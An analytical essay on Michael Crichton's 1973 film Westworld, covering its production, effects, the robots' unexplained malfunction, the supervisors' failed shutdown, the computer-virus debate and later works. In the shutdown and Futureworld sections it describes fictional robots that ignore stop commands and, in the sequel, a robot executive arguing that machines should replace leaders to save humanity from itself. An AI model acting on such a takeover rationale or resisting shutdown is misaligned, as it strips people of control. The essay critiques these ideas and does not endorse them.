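# Michael Crichton's Westworld (1973) and Its Failing Robot Park

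## The film, the park and the Gunslinger

*Westworld* is a 1973 American science fiction film about a holiday resort whose lifelike robots begin to fail and then kill the guests. Michael Crichton, a novelist with a medical degree who had made his name with *The Andromeda Strain*, wrote and directed it for the studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM). Its best-known character is the Gunslinger, a robot gunfighter in black, whom Yul Brynner plays with almost no dialogue. The film was the first feature to use digitally processed images. A sequel, *Futureworld*, followed in 1976 and an HBO television series in 2016. Crichton returned to the idea of a deadly theme park in his novel *Jurassic Park*.

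Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)* has a synopsis and the dialogue. Peter Martin, a Chicago lawyer still sore from a divorce, goes to the resort, Delos, with his friend John Blane, who has been there before. They choose the Wild West. They drink, sleep with robot prostitutes and break out of jail, and Peter twice shoots the Gunslinger, a robot meant to lose its gunfights. Underground, the scientists who run Delos watch the breakdown rate climb but keep the resort open for the guests already there. A mechanical rattlesnake bites John. In the medieval part of the resort, a robot maid refuses a guest, and then a robot knight kills him with a sword. The scientists cut the power, which locks them in the control room. They suffocate there while the robots run on stored charge. The Gunslinger meets the two friends in the street, shoots John dead and follows Peter through the rest of the resort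 and into the tunnels beneath it. Peter throws acid in its face, hides from it under burning torches and sets it alight. In a dungeon he gives water to a chained woman begging for help, and she short-circuits because she is a robot. The burnt Gunslinger attacks once more and collapses. Peter sits on the dungeon steps with the resort's advertising slogan running through his head.

### The design of Delos

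The film opens with a television commercial in which an announcer stops guests on their way home. One says he shot six people. When the announcer corrects him, the man says first that they may have been robots, then that he thinks they were, and finally that he knows they were. Delos sells this uncertainty for $1,000 a day, which Reactor's *Westworld* (2026) estimates is about $7,500 in today's money.

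Each guest picks one of three worlds. Western World, or Westworld, recreates the American frontier of 1880, Medieval World recreates thirteenth-century Europe, and Roman World offers the looser morals of Pompeii. The park recreates the discomforts too. Hot water for a bath costs extra, and when Peter complains about his hotel room, John tells him that if he wanted comfort he should have stayed in Chicago.

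Technicians in an underground control room direct the robots scene by scene. They arrange an affair for one guest in the medieval part of the park, and a technician reports that the staff "programmed infidelity in the queen" two minutes earlier. The queen then warns the guest that the Black Knight has come back to fight him, and lets slip that the knight sees poorly on his left. Staff confirm that the knight will have "left lateral weakness and instability" the next morning, so that the guest will think he has won by cunning.

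The park's safety measures are piecemeal. Guests can hardly tell the robots from other guests. The only giveaway John knows of is the hands, which the makers "haven't perfected" yet. This matters less than it might in Westworld, because the guns, which are real Colts, have a sensor that keeps them from firing at anything with a high body temperature but lets them fire at "something cold, like a machine". When Peter worries that he might kill another guest, John invites him to pull the trigger on him. The gun only clicks, and Peter concludes that the makers have thought of everything.

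The guns' heat sensor protects guests from each other. Guests have little protection from the robots except the robots' programming. The snakes are programmed never to strike, and the Gunslinger always loses the draw. Nobody mentions a sensor for swords, so a guest who fights the Black Knight is relying on the knight's programmed weakness on his left side. We never learn why the Gunslinger's revolver fires at a warm man on the last day. Perhaps the robots' guns never had the sensor, or it failed along with the park's other systems.

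At night, crews repair the damaged robots in an underground workshop, and in the morning the controllers count down to "resort activation". A robot that a guest kills one day is back in the saloon the next. Arriving visitors hear none of this. A voice on the loudspeakers tells them not to be afraid of hurting anything and repeats that "nothing can go wrong". The film scholar Williamson points out in *An Escape into Reality* that MGM's posters changed the promise to "Where nothing can possibly go worng".

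### Origin and production

When Lightman (1973) asked what had inspired the film, in *Behind the Scenes on Westworld*, Crichton gave two examples. At the Kennedy Space Center, he had seen astronauts in training and realised that "they were really being trained to be machines", working to make their responses and even their heartbeats predictable. Disneyland had the opposite, a mechanical Abraham Lincoln that stood up every fifteen minutes to deliver the Gettysburg Address. Crichton wanted to blur the usual distinction between person and machine to see whether this led to other ways of looking at what is human and what is mechanical.

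Crichton may have invented this anecdote. In *Westworld*, a collection of his remarks on the film, he warns that "I make up little stories about how I get ideas". But he held to the theme. In the same remarks, he calls zip codes a concession that people make to machines and expects such concessions to grow, though he doesn't seem much alarmed.

Crichton first tried to write the story as a novel, but it did not work. He told Lightman that the three worlds came from John Ford westerns and Errol Flynn swashbucklers, and that such "movie fantasies" looked very strange on the page. On film he could shoot them as Hollywood had in the 1940s. In the western street scenes, the camera rises and falls on a crane only because the old westerns did it.

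Film Stories' *Westworld* dates the script to August 1972. Every studio except MGM turned it down, and MGM offered $1 million, which Crichton negotiated up to $1.25 million. He shot the film in 30 days, though his cinematographer, Polito (1973), in *The Cinematography of Westworld*, counted 32. The art director, Herman Blumenthal, had $75,000 for twenty sets. He used one underground corridor nine times, then tore out a false wall and turned it into the robot-repair area. Crichton distrusted the studio, so he shot almost no alternative angles to prevent anyone from recutting the film later. When he saw the first assembly, he thought it was horrible.

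MGM's executives were not much happier, and used a test screening to decide how carefully to release the film. Viewers rated it "good" or "excellent" on 95 percent of the response cards. *Westworld* reached cinemas in August 1973, a year after Crichton wrote it, and became MGM's top-grossing film of the year. Film Stories says it recouped its costs within two weeks, but Reactor says it earned twice its budget in its first week.

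### The Gunslinger

In 1960 Brynner had played Chris Adams, who leads the hired gunmen defending a village in the western *The Magnificent Seven*. The Gunslinger wears virtually the same black costume. The producer, Paul Lazarus, remembered Brynner's side making the first approach. According to Reactor, Brynner's agent called, said that the actor needed money, and settled for $75,000 for a part with almost no dialogue.

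The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Westworld* calls the joke "toxic" because it makes a cartoon monster of Chris, a hero modelled on the leader of Akira Kurosawa's *Seven Samurai*. The criticism has some merit, although the joke suits a resort that sells its customers the chance to shoot the man from the movie.

The Gunslinger exists only for guests to shoot. On Peter's first day it jostles him in the saloon, mocks him for spilling his drink and says he needs his mama, until Peter shoots it. The next day it confronts his friend John while he is shaving, and Peter bursts in and shoots it again. When they meet it a third time, in the street, both men are hungover. John finds the whole thing tiresome and asks to fight it himself. The robot shoots him, and John, puzzled, says twice that he has been hit before he dies. Then the robot tells Peter to draw.

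The dialogue gives the robot no motive for this. The robot voices no grievance, and the technicians speak only of machines that have stopped responding. Lightman's introduction to his interview supplies a motive, saying that the robot has begun to react to the pleasure guests take in killing it, feels an urge to shoot back, and becomes more human the closer it comes to killing. Williamson also takes the shooting as a sign of life, a machine asserting its independence from its makers. The scene certainly has that feel, since the film shows the world through the robot's eyes for the first time just afterwards, but this reading is still a guess about what has happened inside the machine.

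During the chase Peter meets a repairman, who asks to see Peter's hands before believing he is a guest. The repairman says the pursuer is a model 404 or perhaps a 406, which would have all the sensory equipment, and calls it "a beautiful machine." He suggests using acid against its vision and noise against its hearing, but says Peter has no chance anyway. Soon afterwards the Gunslinger shoots the repairman.

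The robot's limited senses give Peter a chance. In the underground workshop he lies still on a table among the broken robots. The Gunslinger sees the world as a coarse mosaic that shows only rough shape, colour and movement, so for a while Peter passes for a broken robot. Then, as Williamson describes it, he moves slightly and gives himself away. Peter throws acid in the Gunslinger's face and runs. The scene uses the astronaut half of Crichton's idea for suspense, with a man surviving by passing for a machine.

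With its optical inputs damaged, the Gunslinger hunts by heat, using the "new infrared units" that Delos's repair crew installed after one of its defeats, when they also sharpened its hearing. It loses Peter when he stands under flaming torches, because his body heat does not stand out against them. Peter then takes a torch and sets the robot on fire. Crichton had first planned to have the robot torn apart on a medieval rack, so that a simple machine would destroy a complicated one, but he gave up the idea when it looked foolish in practice.

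Polito fitted Brynner with silvered contact lenses that reflected 80 percent of the light, to make his eyes look electronic. For the acid effect, the crew mixed make-up with Alka-Seltzer, which fizzed on contact with water. By the end, the Gunslinger's face is open, with wires visible behind it. According to *How the Science Fictional West Was Won* (2022), this gradual destruction strips away the western and exposes the science fiction underneath.

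### How the film-makers produced the robot's vision

The mosaic that hides Peter on the repair table was harder to produce than anything else in the film. Crichton reasoned that he should use a machine to show a machine's point of view. The effects houses of the day had no computers. They altered film photographically, and he thought the results always looked like darkroom work. So he went to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, which processed pictures from NASA's space probes. Its engineers had only processed single images, and two minutes of film at 24 frames a second meant processing 2,880. The laboratory quoted nine months and $200,000, but Crichton had six months to finish and release the entire film. John Whitney Jr., an experimental film-maker and computer animator, agreed to do the job in four months for $20,000.

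Whitney (1973) explains in *Creating the Special Effects for Westworld* that he borrowed the principle from the laboratory's pictures of Mars. A scanner breaks an image into points and gives each point a number for its shade of grey. A computer can then change the numbers and build a new picture from them. Whitney had trouble finding equipment. The Pasadena laboratory asked for $100,000 for playback time alone, five times his whole budget. By chance, he then found that a Los Angeles company, Information International, had built a prototype that could handle ordinary 35mm film and hold each frame steady.

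MGM's optical department first made black-and-white separations from the colour negative, each recording one component of the colour. The machine scanned every separation into numbers, frame by frame, and the computer grouped the numbers into a grid of rectangles and stored them on tape. Whitney played the tape back on the screen of a high-resolution oscilloscope and photographed it one frame at a time. He then recombined the separations through coloured filters in an optical printer, a device for rephotographing film onto film. The rectangles look square in the cinema because Panavision squeezes a wide picture onto the film and the projector stretches it out again.

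Whitney ran tests in theatres of different sizes to decide how coarse to make the grid, because its apparent coarseness depends on the size of the screen and the viewer's distance from it. He settled on 3,600 rectangles. A picture that coarse needs strong contrast to keep the people in it visible. For one sequence the crew put Richard Benjamin, who plays Peter, in white clothes, gloves, make-up and hair spray. Polito thought he looked as if he had fallen into a barrel of flour. For shots against the blue sky, the crew painted Benjamin's double bright red.

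The tests took two months. By Whitney's figures, each frame then took about a minute, and a ten-second sequence took eight hours. Ten seconds is 240 frames, or four hours at that rate, so the eight hours presumably covers more than one pass. The finished film has 14 of these sequences, and Whitney printed only the red record for four of them. Crichton noted that, seven years later, similar blocks were a cliché of perfume advertisements.

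### Later screen killers

John Carpenter, who directed *Halloween* (1978), has named the Gunslinger several times as a source for the film's masked killer, Michael Myers. He told Revolver that he saw Brynner's "unkillable robot" and thought it was a really cool character, "but it evolved". /Film's *Some Of John Carpenter's Inspiration For Michael Myers' Character* quotes him telling *Interview* magazine that *Westworld* was "the main influence" because the robot kept coming back and would not stop. Carpenter described a second source in a 2003 documentary, according to BroBible's *The Story Of The Boy John Carpenter Used As Inspiration*. It was a boy of 12 or 13 whose look had stayed with him since a college visit to a mental institution in Kentucky.

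*The Terminator* (1984) owes a looser debt to the Gunslinger. Its director, James Cameron, traces the film to a fever dream he had in Rome in 1981, in which a chrome skeleton came out of a fire. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream* he says that his killer cyborg has as much of Michael Myers in it as of Brynner's robot or Roy Batty, the android in *Blade Runner*. Since Myers himself came partly from Brynner, some of the Gunslinger's influence must have reached Cameron indirectly. Cameron also had Brynner's performance directly in mind. "My great aspiration was to do better than Yul Brynner in 'Westworld,'" he said in an interview quoted in /Film's *James Cameron Tried To Outdo A Specific Sci-Fi Movie With The Terminator*, and he thought Arnold Schwarzenegger had far surpassed Brynner. Schwarzenegger names Brynner's performance as an inspiration in Gulf News' *Arnold Schwarzenegger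 on revisiting ‘Terminator’ legacy*. Reactor goes further and sees the Gunslinger behind just about every silent, black-clad pursuer in film since, but that claim rests more on resemblance than on anything those film-makers have said.

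## How the malfunction spreads and why the engineers fail to stop it

By the time Peter and John reach Delos, its robots have been failing at a rising rate for about six weeks. The supervisors, the scientists who run the resort, review the figures at a meeting on the night after the two men's first day. According to the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, computers had predicted 0.3 malfunctions for every 24 hours of operation, or roughly one every three days. The resort kept to that rate from opening day, and the staff coped with the breakdowns, most of which were minor. Then the rate in Roman World rose, doubling within a week.

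The kind of breakdown changed too. The supervisors distinguish peripheral breakdowns from central ones, and in Roman World the central ones were growing out of proportion to the rest. A scene in the repair workshop just before the meeting suggests the difference. A robot woman has fallen over that afternoon, and the technician suspects a sensor but says they will have to open her up if the fault is in the central unit. Another robot is in for a "central malfunction", and the reply is "Another one?" Unlike a robot that falls over because of a bad sensor, one with a bad central unit still has a working body and might do anything with it.

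The engineers found and corrected a problem with humidity control, and believed for a while that they had "regained homeostasis". Damp air was a reasonable suspect around electronics, but the breakdown rate kept rising. Medieval World began to have trouble, and by the night of the meeting the breakdowns had reached Western World. The next day a controller reports an air conditioning problem in one section and sends out a crew. Nobody connects this with the earlier humidity problem, and the two may be unrelated.

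Nobody gives a total for the six weeks either, so the figures below are only an illustration. They compare a resort that has a constant 0.3 faults a day with one where the rate starts at 0.3 and doubles every week.

| Week | Steady rate: faults that week | Steady rate: total so far | Doubling rate: faults that week | Doubling rate: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
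| 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 33.6 | 65.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 12.6 | 67.2 | 132.3 |

The steady resort has about 13 faults in six weeks and the other about 132, but the two look similar early on. If faults occur at random, a resort with a steady rate will still have six or more in its first two weeks about one time in four, so a supervisor could reasonably dismiss that many as bad luck. He could not dismiss 14 by the end of the third week, because a steady resort would have that many less than one time in a hundred. By the sixth week, the second resort would have nearly ten faults a day. The dialogue reports only one doubling, in one of the three worlds, so Delos may be well short of this. Still, a rate that keeps rising for weeks despite a repair is hard to attribute to luck.

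### A disease of machinery

One supervisor compares the pattern to "an infectious-disease process" that has moved through the resort one world at a time. The others reply that there may be "superficial similarities to disease", but that this is only a theoretical concept and there are many ways to order the data. One finds it difficult to believe in a disease of machinery. Bigliardi (2019), in *We Don’t Know Exactly How They Work*, says the supervisor's colleagues play down both his data and his hypothesis.

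The engineers who doubt that the malfunction is contagious have a stronger case than they present in the film. Every robot at Delos might contain the same part, which wears out after a certain number of hours. If the Roman robots had been used the hardest, the part would fail first in Roman World, then in Medieval World, then in Western World, without anything passing between the robots. A design flaw that appears only in certain conditions could produce the same pattern, as could a bad batch of spares. In the workshop scene, a supervisor tells his technician to replace a whole unit rather than try to repair it. If some of the replacements were faulty, the repair crews would be spreading the malfunction.

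The supervisors can't choose between these explanations using only the times and places of the breakdowns. If wear were the cause, the robots with the most hours of use would fail most often. A design flaw would affect particular models, and an infection would spread between robots that had been in contact, though it is unclear what would count as contact. Nobody at the meeting offers figures on use, model or contact.

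The supervisor answers that these are not ordinary machines but are "almost as complicated as living organisms". Some have been "designed by other computers", he adds, and "We don't know exactly how they work." An engineer who is stuck on an ordinary machine can consult the drawings or the person who made them, but for some of the robots at Delos there may be no such person.

The remark undermines his colleagues' confidence, because they can't rule out a disease of machinery by saying that machines don't behave that way if they don't know how these machines behave. It doesn't establish that the robots have a disease, since an infection is only one of many possible explanations. But his colleagues' objection was always to the name. A flaw in the central units would be just as dangerous to the guests as an infection, and in either case the first step is to take the affected robots away from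 people.

The film cuts to the next morning, when a man in the control room orders scrambled eggs, bacon and cinnamon toast for delivery to Console 3. A colleague finds a grounding fault in one unit and tries a bypass. Then they count down and switch the resort on.

### The decision to stay open

That day the mechanical rattlesnake bites John. The bite leaves only minor puncture wounds, but John knows at once that it should not have happened. Peter wonders whether it is part of the entertainment. His mistake is reasonable, because the resort sells danger, and this makes guests poor at noticing when something has gone wrong. The medieval guest and John will both later mistake their last fights for part of the programme.

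One supervisor calls the bite inexcusable and orders "a total post", meaning a post-mortem, on the snake and a check of the other snakes' central mechanisms that night. The post-mortem finds that the logic circuits failed to respond, but it finds no mechanical damage, tampering or clue to the cause.

At their second meeting, one of the supervisors proposes closing the resort for a month. Another thinks this rash. The first answers that a snake has injured a guest and they can't allow that to happen. Someone replies that many things at Delos are potentially dangerous and that this is part of the appeal. As a compromise, they decide to announce that the resort is overbooked, admit nobody new, and take care of the guests already there. One person warns that they are in desperate trouble if they can't ensure those guests' safety, and another replies that they can.

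The supervisors' compromise, to admit no new guests but let the current ones finish their holidays, has some logic. Guests at Delos stay for a limited time (a man in the opening commercial has just spent two weeks as sheriff), so the supervisors have in effect chosen to close the resort slowly, without the embarrassment of announcing it. But they are betting that nothing serious will happen before the last guests leave, even though the breakdown rate has been rising for six weeks. The plan also does least for the guests already inside, who are in the most danger. If the robots are unsafe enough to turn new guests away, the current guests need to leave too.

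Before the snake struck, the controllers had scheduled a broadsword fight for the medieval guest on the following morning, his last at the resort. The supervisors could have taken the smaller precaution of cancelling the sword fights and gunfights and leaving everything else running, but nobody suggests it. That same night, the repair crew upgrades the Gunslinger's sight and hearing.

Crichton said of the second meeting, where people discuss whether to shut the resort down, "I think the movie was as much about that decision as anything." He was speaking in *Reflections Of A New Designer*, a 1985 *Compute!* magazine piece about his adventure game *Amazon*. He complained that everyone remembered Brynner running amok and forgot the people at the meeting, who "just didn't think it was really going to happen." He thought technology reflects how people think because people make it, and did not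 see it as something outside that attacks us. Cars that won't brake, he said, exist because people didn't design them right.

FictionMachine's *Have we got a vacation for you* (2017) follows Crichton's lead and blames the disaster on arrogant designers and executives who do a sloppy job and assume everything will work. That is a little harsh on the designers. The supervisors had predicted a breakdown rate, noticed when it changed, tried a repair and cut open the snake, and at least one of them wanted to close the resort. They investigated fairly well, but their mistake was to keep the resort running in the meantime.

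Nobody at the second meeting mentions revenue, refunds or the cost of a month's closure. The closest they come is the remark about the resort's appeal and the false story about overbooking, which protects its reputation. Many viewers still assume that the motive was money. Delos's high prices make that assumption understandable, and Gerald Mead and Sam Appelbaum, two critics whom Bigliardi discusses, found an explicit criticism of commercial exploitation in the film.

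The commercial motive appears later that night, after the robot maid has refused a guest's advances and the controllers have sent her for repair. The workshop finds "no apparent trouble", which puzzles the staff, because she is a sex model and was not following her programming. When one of them asks whether the resort will shut down, another says no, because the directors feel that closing now "would hurt tourist confidence." The business concern here is reputation, and the only evidence for it is one employee's report of what the directors think. Bigliardi's synopsis attributes this worry to the supervisors themselves. It is unclear from the dialogue whether the directors and the supervisors are the same people, or whether anyone told the directors about the maid.

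### The shutdown

The next morning the Black Knight interrupts the medieval guest at breakfast, and the guest asks if they can talk it over. The controllers, watching on full monitor, let the fight go ahead. One of them reports that they are "losing a little tolerance", and moments later someone orders an immediate shutdown. The circuits do not respond, and neither do the robots when the controllers cut their power. By the time the controllers cut the main power grid for the whole resort, the knight has killed the guest.

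Each of these steps depends on something the staff have not checked. A stop command works only if the robot still obeys commands, and the snake and the maid had already shown that some did not. Cutting the power stops a robot immediately only if it has no power of its own. After the grid is down, someone in the control room explains that the robots are "running on stored charge." Some will begin to run down in an hour, but others can last for twelve. The staff evidently know about the reserves, since they can quote the figures, but they haven't planned a shutdown around them.

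With the power grid off, the robots last longer than the people in the control room, whose doors and ventilation are electric. They try to switch the grid back on, but the relays seem to have frozen. The temperature reaches 98 degrees Fahrenheit, and the oxygen level drops to 17 percent, compared with about 21 percent in ordinary air, and keeps falling. The people in the control room suffocate. By then, the Gunslinger has already shot John in the street above.

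Cutting the power made some sense, because it would have stopped every robot in the end. If the staff had first taken the guests out, and could have opened a door by hand, they might have waited for the charge to run down. Kevin LaGrandeur, another critic in Bigliardi's survey, says that the robots kill because Delos put them to work without thorough checks or adequate failsafe devices. The point about failsafe devices is easy to accept. The emergency switch left the dangerous machines running for up to twelve hours and trapped the only people who could help. A single drill would have revealed this design fault, even to people who didn't understand a robot's central unit.

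It is hard to judge whether more inspections would have found the fault. The staff already check the robots constantly, and they find nothing when they examine the snake and the maid, so more checks of the same kind might have found nothing either.

### "Central mechanism psychosis"

The film never explains what went wrong with the robots. Vincent Canby, reviewing it for the *New York Times* in November 1973, thought this was a failure of the script. He complained that Crichton could offer "no better explanation" for the bloody robot rebellion than an epidemic of "central mechanism psychosis".

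The phrase comes up in the film as a question, right after the supervisors learn that the snake's post-mortem found no clue. It is worthless as an explanation, but nobody offers it as one. The staff have talked like doctors all along, mentioning homeostasis, a post-mortem and a robot's "visual cortex". Crichton had a medical degree and would have known that doctors often name a condition long before they can say what causes it. The supervisors likewise have a name for robots that misbehave without visible damage, but they don't know the cause.

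So the missing explanation can be defended as the point of the story. If a technician had held up a burnt-out part in the last scene, the supervisor who said they didn't know how the robots worked would have been wrong, at least about anything that mattered. The decision to stay open is interesting because the supervisors have to make it without knowing the cause. If the film revealed a cause afterwards, they would just be people who had missed a clue.

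This defence may give Crichton too much credit. In a memo to his designers about the robot repair room, he wrote that "this movie is fantasy" and that he didn't really care whether the equipment was appropriate, so long as it looked impressive and organised. He may have left out the cause of the malfunction simply because he didn't have one. The synopsis on his website blames "a programming error", but no one in the film finds such an error, and every time the staff look for a cause, they find none.

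### Did the film predict the computer virus?

In the first meeting, the supervisor speaks of an "infectious-disease process". No character says "virus" or suggests that a program is copying itself from robot to robot. KQED (2018) nevertheless wrote that *Westworld* "predicted computer viruses", and FictionMachine thinks the meeting may contain the earliest on-screen reference to one.

If that suggestion is right, the malfunction would be a computer virus. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) defines a virus as a segment of machine code that copies itself, perhaps in modified form, into other programs, and spreads further when those programs run. Something like this could have happened at Delos, where one control room directs all the robots and one workshop repairs them. But the film doesn't establish whether the malfunction spreads from robot to robot, or how it would. The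 staff also check the robot snake for tampering and find none, whereas the early fictional viruses are all created deliberately.

Stories about programs that spread between computers were in print before the film came out. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) quotes Gregory Benford's "The Scarred Man", published in *Venture* magazine in May 1970. In the story, two men write a program called VIRUS that makes a computer dial random telephone numbers until another computer answers, then passes itself on to that computer. The infected machines run slowly, and the men get rich selling the cure, VACCINE.

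David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) describes a very similar VIRUS program. Gerrold later rewrote the book, but the researcher Steve Bellovin showed that the passage was in the original edition by quoting from it in a post reproduced in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"* (1994).

According to a message quoted in McCandlish (2019), *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, Spafford credits Gerrold with the first use of "virus" for unwanted computer code, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest citation is also his novel. But Benford's program had the name two years earlier, according to the same message. Neither man seems to have invented the idea from nothing. By 3OHA's account, Gerrold heard it as a programmer's joke in the summer of 1968, and Benford tried out a self-spreading program at a Californian laboratory around 1969.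 The idea of a computer virus was therefore already a few years old when Crichton finished his script in August 1972, and his supervisors' version of it is much vaguer than Benford's or Gerrold's.

Jonathan Nolan, who created the HBO series with Lisa Joy, says in an interview reproduced on Crichton's website that the film was shot in the same year as the appearance of "the first actual computer virus", or the year before. According to FictionMachine, pre-production began only in November 1972, so the shoot must have fallen in 1973, which would date the first virus to 1973 or 1974. (Crichton's website puts the shoot in the spring of 1972, before Crichton had finished the script.) In Yarm's *WIRED* interview, *Western Union the Couple Behind HBO's WestWorld*, Nolan says that he looked it up and that the first virus in the wild came in 1974.

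The date is hard to defend, and it is too late if any program that spreads between computers counts. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, says that the first version deleted itself from each machine as it left, and that Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson later made one that left copies behind. Neither did any harm. The operators of the computers, 28 at most, had agreed to the test, so Creeper was hardly spreading in the wild. Kopriva classes it as a benign worm, a worm being a program that travels by itself without altering other programs.

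By Spafford's stricter definition, 1974 is too early. He dates the first real viruses to about 1980, on Apple II computers, and the first to circulate widely, Elk Cloner, to 1981. Nolan may have been thinking of Rabbit, a program usually dated to 1974, which copied itself until it overloaded the computer it was on but did not spread to others. Kopriva notes that some sources date a program of that kind to as early as 1969.

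## What Futureworld, Jurassic Park and the HBO series changed

Crichton left the fault at Delos unexplained. Futureworld and the HBO series supplied explanations, and Crichton himself explained more in Jurassic Park. An explanation also changes the rest of the story, because somebody may know the cause, and if somebody planned the disaster, the machines may have a goal. In the 1973 film, nobody can tell what the Gunslinger wants, or whether it wants anything.

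### Futureworld

Crichton did not want to make a sequel, so Paul Lazarus, the first film's producer, developed one without him, about robots that copy world leaders. MGM would make only one science fiction film that year and chose *Logan's Run*, so James Aubrey, the studio's former president, found the money at American International Pictures. Richard T. Heffron directed *Futureworld* from a screenplay by Mayo Simon and George Schenck, and the film opened in July 1976.

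Futureworld begins two years after the disaster, which killed more than 50 guests and killed or injured 95 of the staff. Delos has spent $1.5 billion on safety, closed Westworld and reopened with a spa and a simulated space station, which gives the film its title. To get good publicity, it invites the newspaper reporter Chuck Browning and the television reporter Tracy Ballard. Ballard is enthusiastic, but Browning has reason to be wary, because a man who promised him information about Delos has died in front of him, leaving an envelope of cuttings about prominent people.

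A Delos executive called Duffy shows them round. The technicians in the new control room are robots, which Ballard learns after trying to seduce one. Dr Schneider, the scientific director, partly blames the earlier disaster on "the human flaws of our controllers". He says their robot replacements have no ego and so no hang-ups.

Schneider is partly right, since the staff kept the resort open after the snake bite and let the Black Knight's last fight go ahead. But the robots had been failing for weeks before, and only the people Schneider has replaced had noticed. His remedy could also make things worse, because if the original fault lay in a part that all the robots share, or spread from one robot to another, he has now installed it in the control room.

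None of this matters, because the robots in *Futureworld* work perfectly. Delos drugs the reporters' dinner, and technicians scan their bodies while they sleep. Ballard wakes frightened and thinks it was a nightmare. Harry Croft, a mechanic who has worked at Delos since it opened and lives beneath it with a faceless robot, helps them investigate. Robots constantly use one locked door that he has never got through. Browning and Croft work out that the lock responds to a robot's eyes, so Croft destroys a robot and takes its face. Behind the door are duplicates of the two reporters, a Russian general and a Japanese politician, all with instructions to serve Delos and kill the people they copy.

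Duffy is waiting when the reporters return to their rooms. He tells them that the human being is "a very unstable, irrational, violent animal". He says Delos's probability studies indicate that people, if left alone, will destroy much of the planet before the decade is out, and Delos does not intend to let human mistakes destroy it. Duplicates in positions of power will prevent this, and duplicate reporters will help the public forget Westworld. Ballard shoots him, and Browning pulls back Duffy's face and finds a machine underneath.

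Duffy's argument depends on a forecast we have to take on trust. Even if the forecast is right, it only supports restraining people somehow, not a holiday company murdering politicians and reporters. The duplicates are also ordered to protect Delos, a much narrower aim than protecting the planet. Bigliardi finds the same ambiguity in the film as a whole. Duffy talks openly about money and the resort's success, so the threat could be corporate greed or two villains who happen to run a corporation. We can't tell whether a Delos that stuck to holidays would be safe.

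Duffy has a motive and can state it, which makes *Futureworld* a different kind of story. The supervisors in the first film had nobody to accuse and no plot to uncover. Browning and Ballard are reporters facing a conspiracy, which they can expose by finding a witness, getting behind the locked door and publishing. Daniel Dinello, one of the critics Bigliardi surveys, thinks the sequel "goes further" than the original because its technology seems to have an agenda of its own. But a machine with a plan is easier to understand than one whose makers can't explain its behavior, so in that respect the sequel retreats. John Pym, who reviewed the film for *The Monthly Film Bulletin* in 1976, was disappointed that the writers had neglected the implications of robots that program themselves and settled for a caper.

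### Egoless robots and perfect copies

Duffy and Schneider's explanations become less consistent as they go on. Schneider says that his robots have no ego, yet, as Bigliardi points out, the machines have a plan for their own survival and advancement. This may be the easiest contradiction to excuse, because Schneider was describing the technicians, and Duffy may be a different model. Schneider was also giving a publicity tour to two people he meant to replace, so he had reason to make his robots sound harmless.

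A harder problem to explain away is that Delos prefers machines because people are flawed, yet its duplicates copy the flaws. Browning's duplicate admits to being a terrible shot and afraid of heights. Bigliardi asks what is superior about machines as flawed as their originals. The best answer is probably that they obey Delos, so a duplicate general with the original's temper would at least act in Delos's interest. But Duffy's complaint was that people are unstable and violent, and obeying Delos would not make their duplicates any less so.

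Duffy insists that the duplicates are living beings, grown from the genetic information in the victims' own cells, with no mechanical parts. He is a machine himself, so a robot is replacing people with living copies to save the world from humans. Bigliardi adds that we never find out whether there was once a human Duffy. Schneider may be a machine as well, though the film barely hints at it. That would mean the robots have already taken over the company, rather than that a man is using them to seize power.

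Duffy also says that even those who create the duplicates can't tell them from the originals. This is the closest *Futureworld* comes to the ignorance of the first film's supervisors, and it defeats Delos. The duplicates hunt the reporters through the resort, and one of each pair dies, but we don't see which. Browning kisses Ballard to find out whether she is the real one, on the theory that nobody can fake a passionate kiss. The test is shaky, since her duplicate has her body and knows the details of her life. At the exit, Schneider checks that the duplicates are the ones leaving. Browning and Ballard pose as their copies, promise him favourable stories and walk past. He learns his mistake when Ballard's wounded duplicate staggers into view. Peter Martin used a similar trick in the first film when he hid from the Gunslinger by passing for a broken robot.

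Brynner is the only member of the original cast to return in the sequel, and he appears in a dream. Delos is developing a device that records a person's most private desires on video. When Ballard tries it, we see inside her mind, as we never saw inside the Gunslinger's in the first film. In her fantasy the Gunslinger rescues her, dances with her and kisses her. The sequence helps the plot a little by giving Browning time to slip away and find Croft, but the Gunslinger is an image of what Ballard wants rather than a robot, and he has no part in the conspiracy.

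Critics disagreed about *Futureworld*. Richard Eder of the *New York Times* called it "full of computers and empty of thought", while Kevin Thomas of the *Los Angeles Times* thought it was a decided improvement on the original. Like *Westworld*, it has a place in the history of film effects. It was the first major feature to use three-dimensional computer graphics, including a digitised version of the left hand of Edwin Catmull, who later co-founded Pixar.

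*Beyond Westworld*, a 1980 CBS series, blames the original disaster on sabotage by Simon Quaid, a scientist who has taken more than two hundred robots and uses them to replace people in key positions. The first episode keeps the idea that other computers designed the robots' circuitry, although it is no longer needed to explain the disaster. CBS showed three of the five episodes.

### Jurassic Park

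In Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), the businessman John Hammond fills an island with cloned dinosaurs and invites a few experts to inspect it before it opens. Like *Westworld*, the novel has a park that sells contact with something dangerous, a control room whose staff believe their screens show them everything, and managers who went ahead despite a warning. The park also loses power, and as at Delos, the engineers make things worse when they try to regain control. Dennis Nedry, the programmer, disables the security systems to steal embryos for a rival company. To undo his work, the staff shut everything down and restart it, but they don't notice that the park is now running on auxiliary power, which does not supply the electric fences.

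Inverse's *Old Town Road* calls *Westworld* "the original Jurassic Park", and Bigliardi also sees strong resemblances. By Crichton's own account, the novel *Jurassic Park* began with a screenplay he wrote in the early 1980s about a graduate student who recreates a dinosaur. He wasn't satisfied with it. He reasoned that genetic research was expensive and nobody had a pressing need for a dinosaur, so the money would have to come from entertainment. That reasoning leads to a park without relying on *Westworld*. Crichton almost certainly noticed the similarity, but the idea that he set out to rework his film is an inference from the resemblance.

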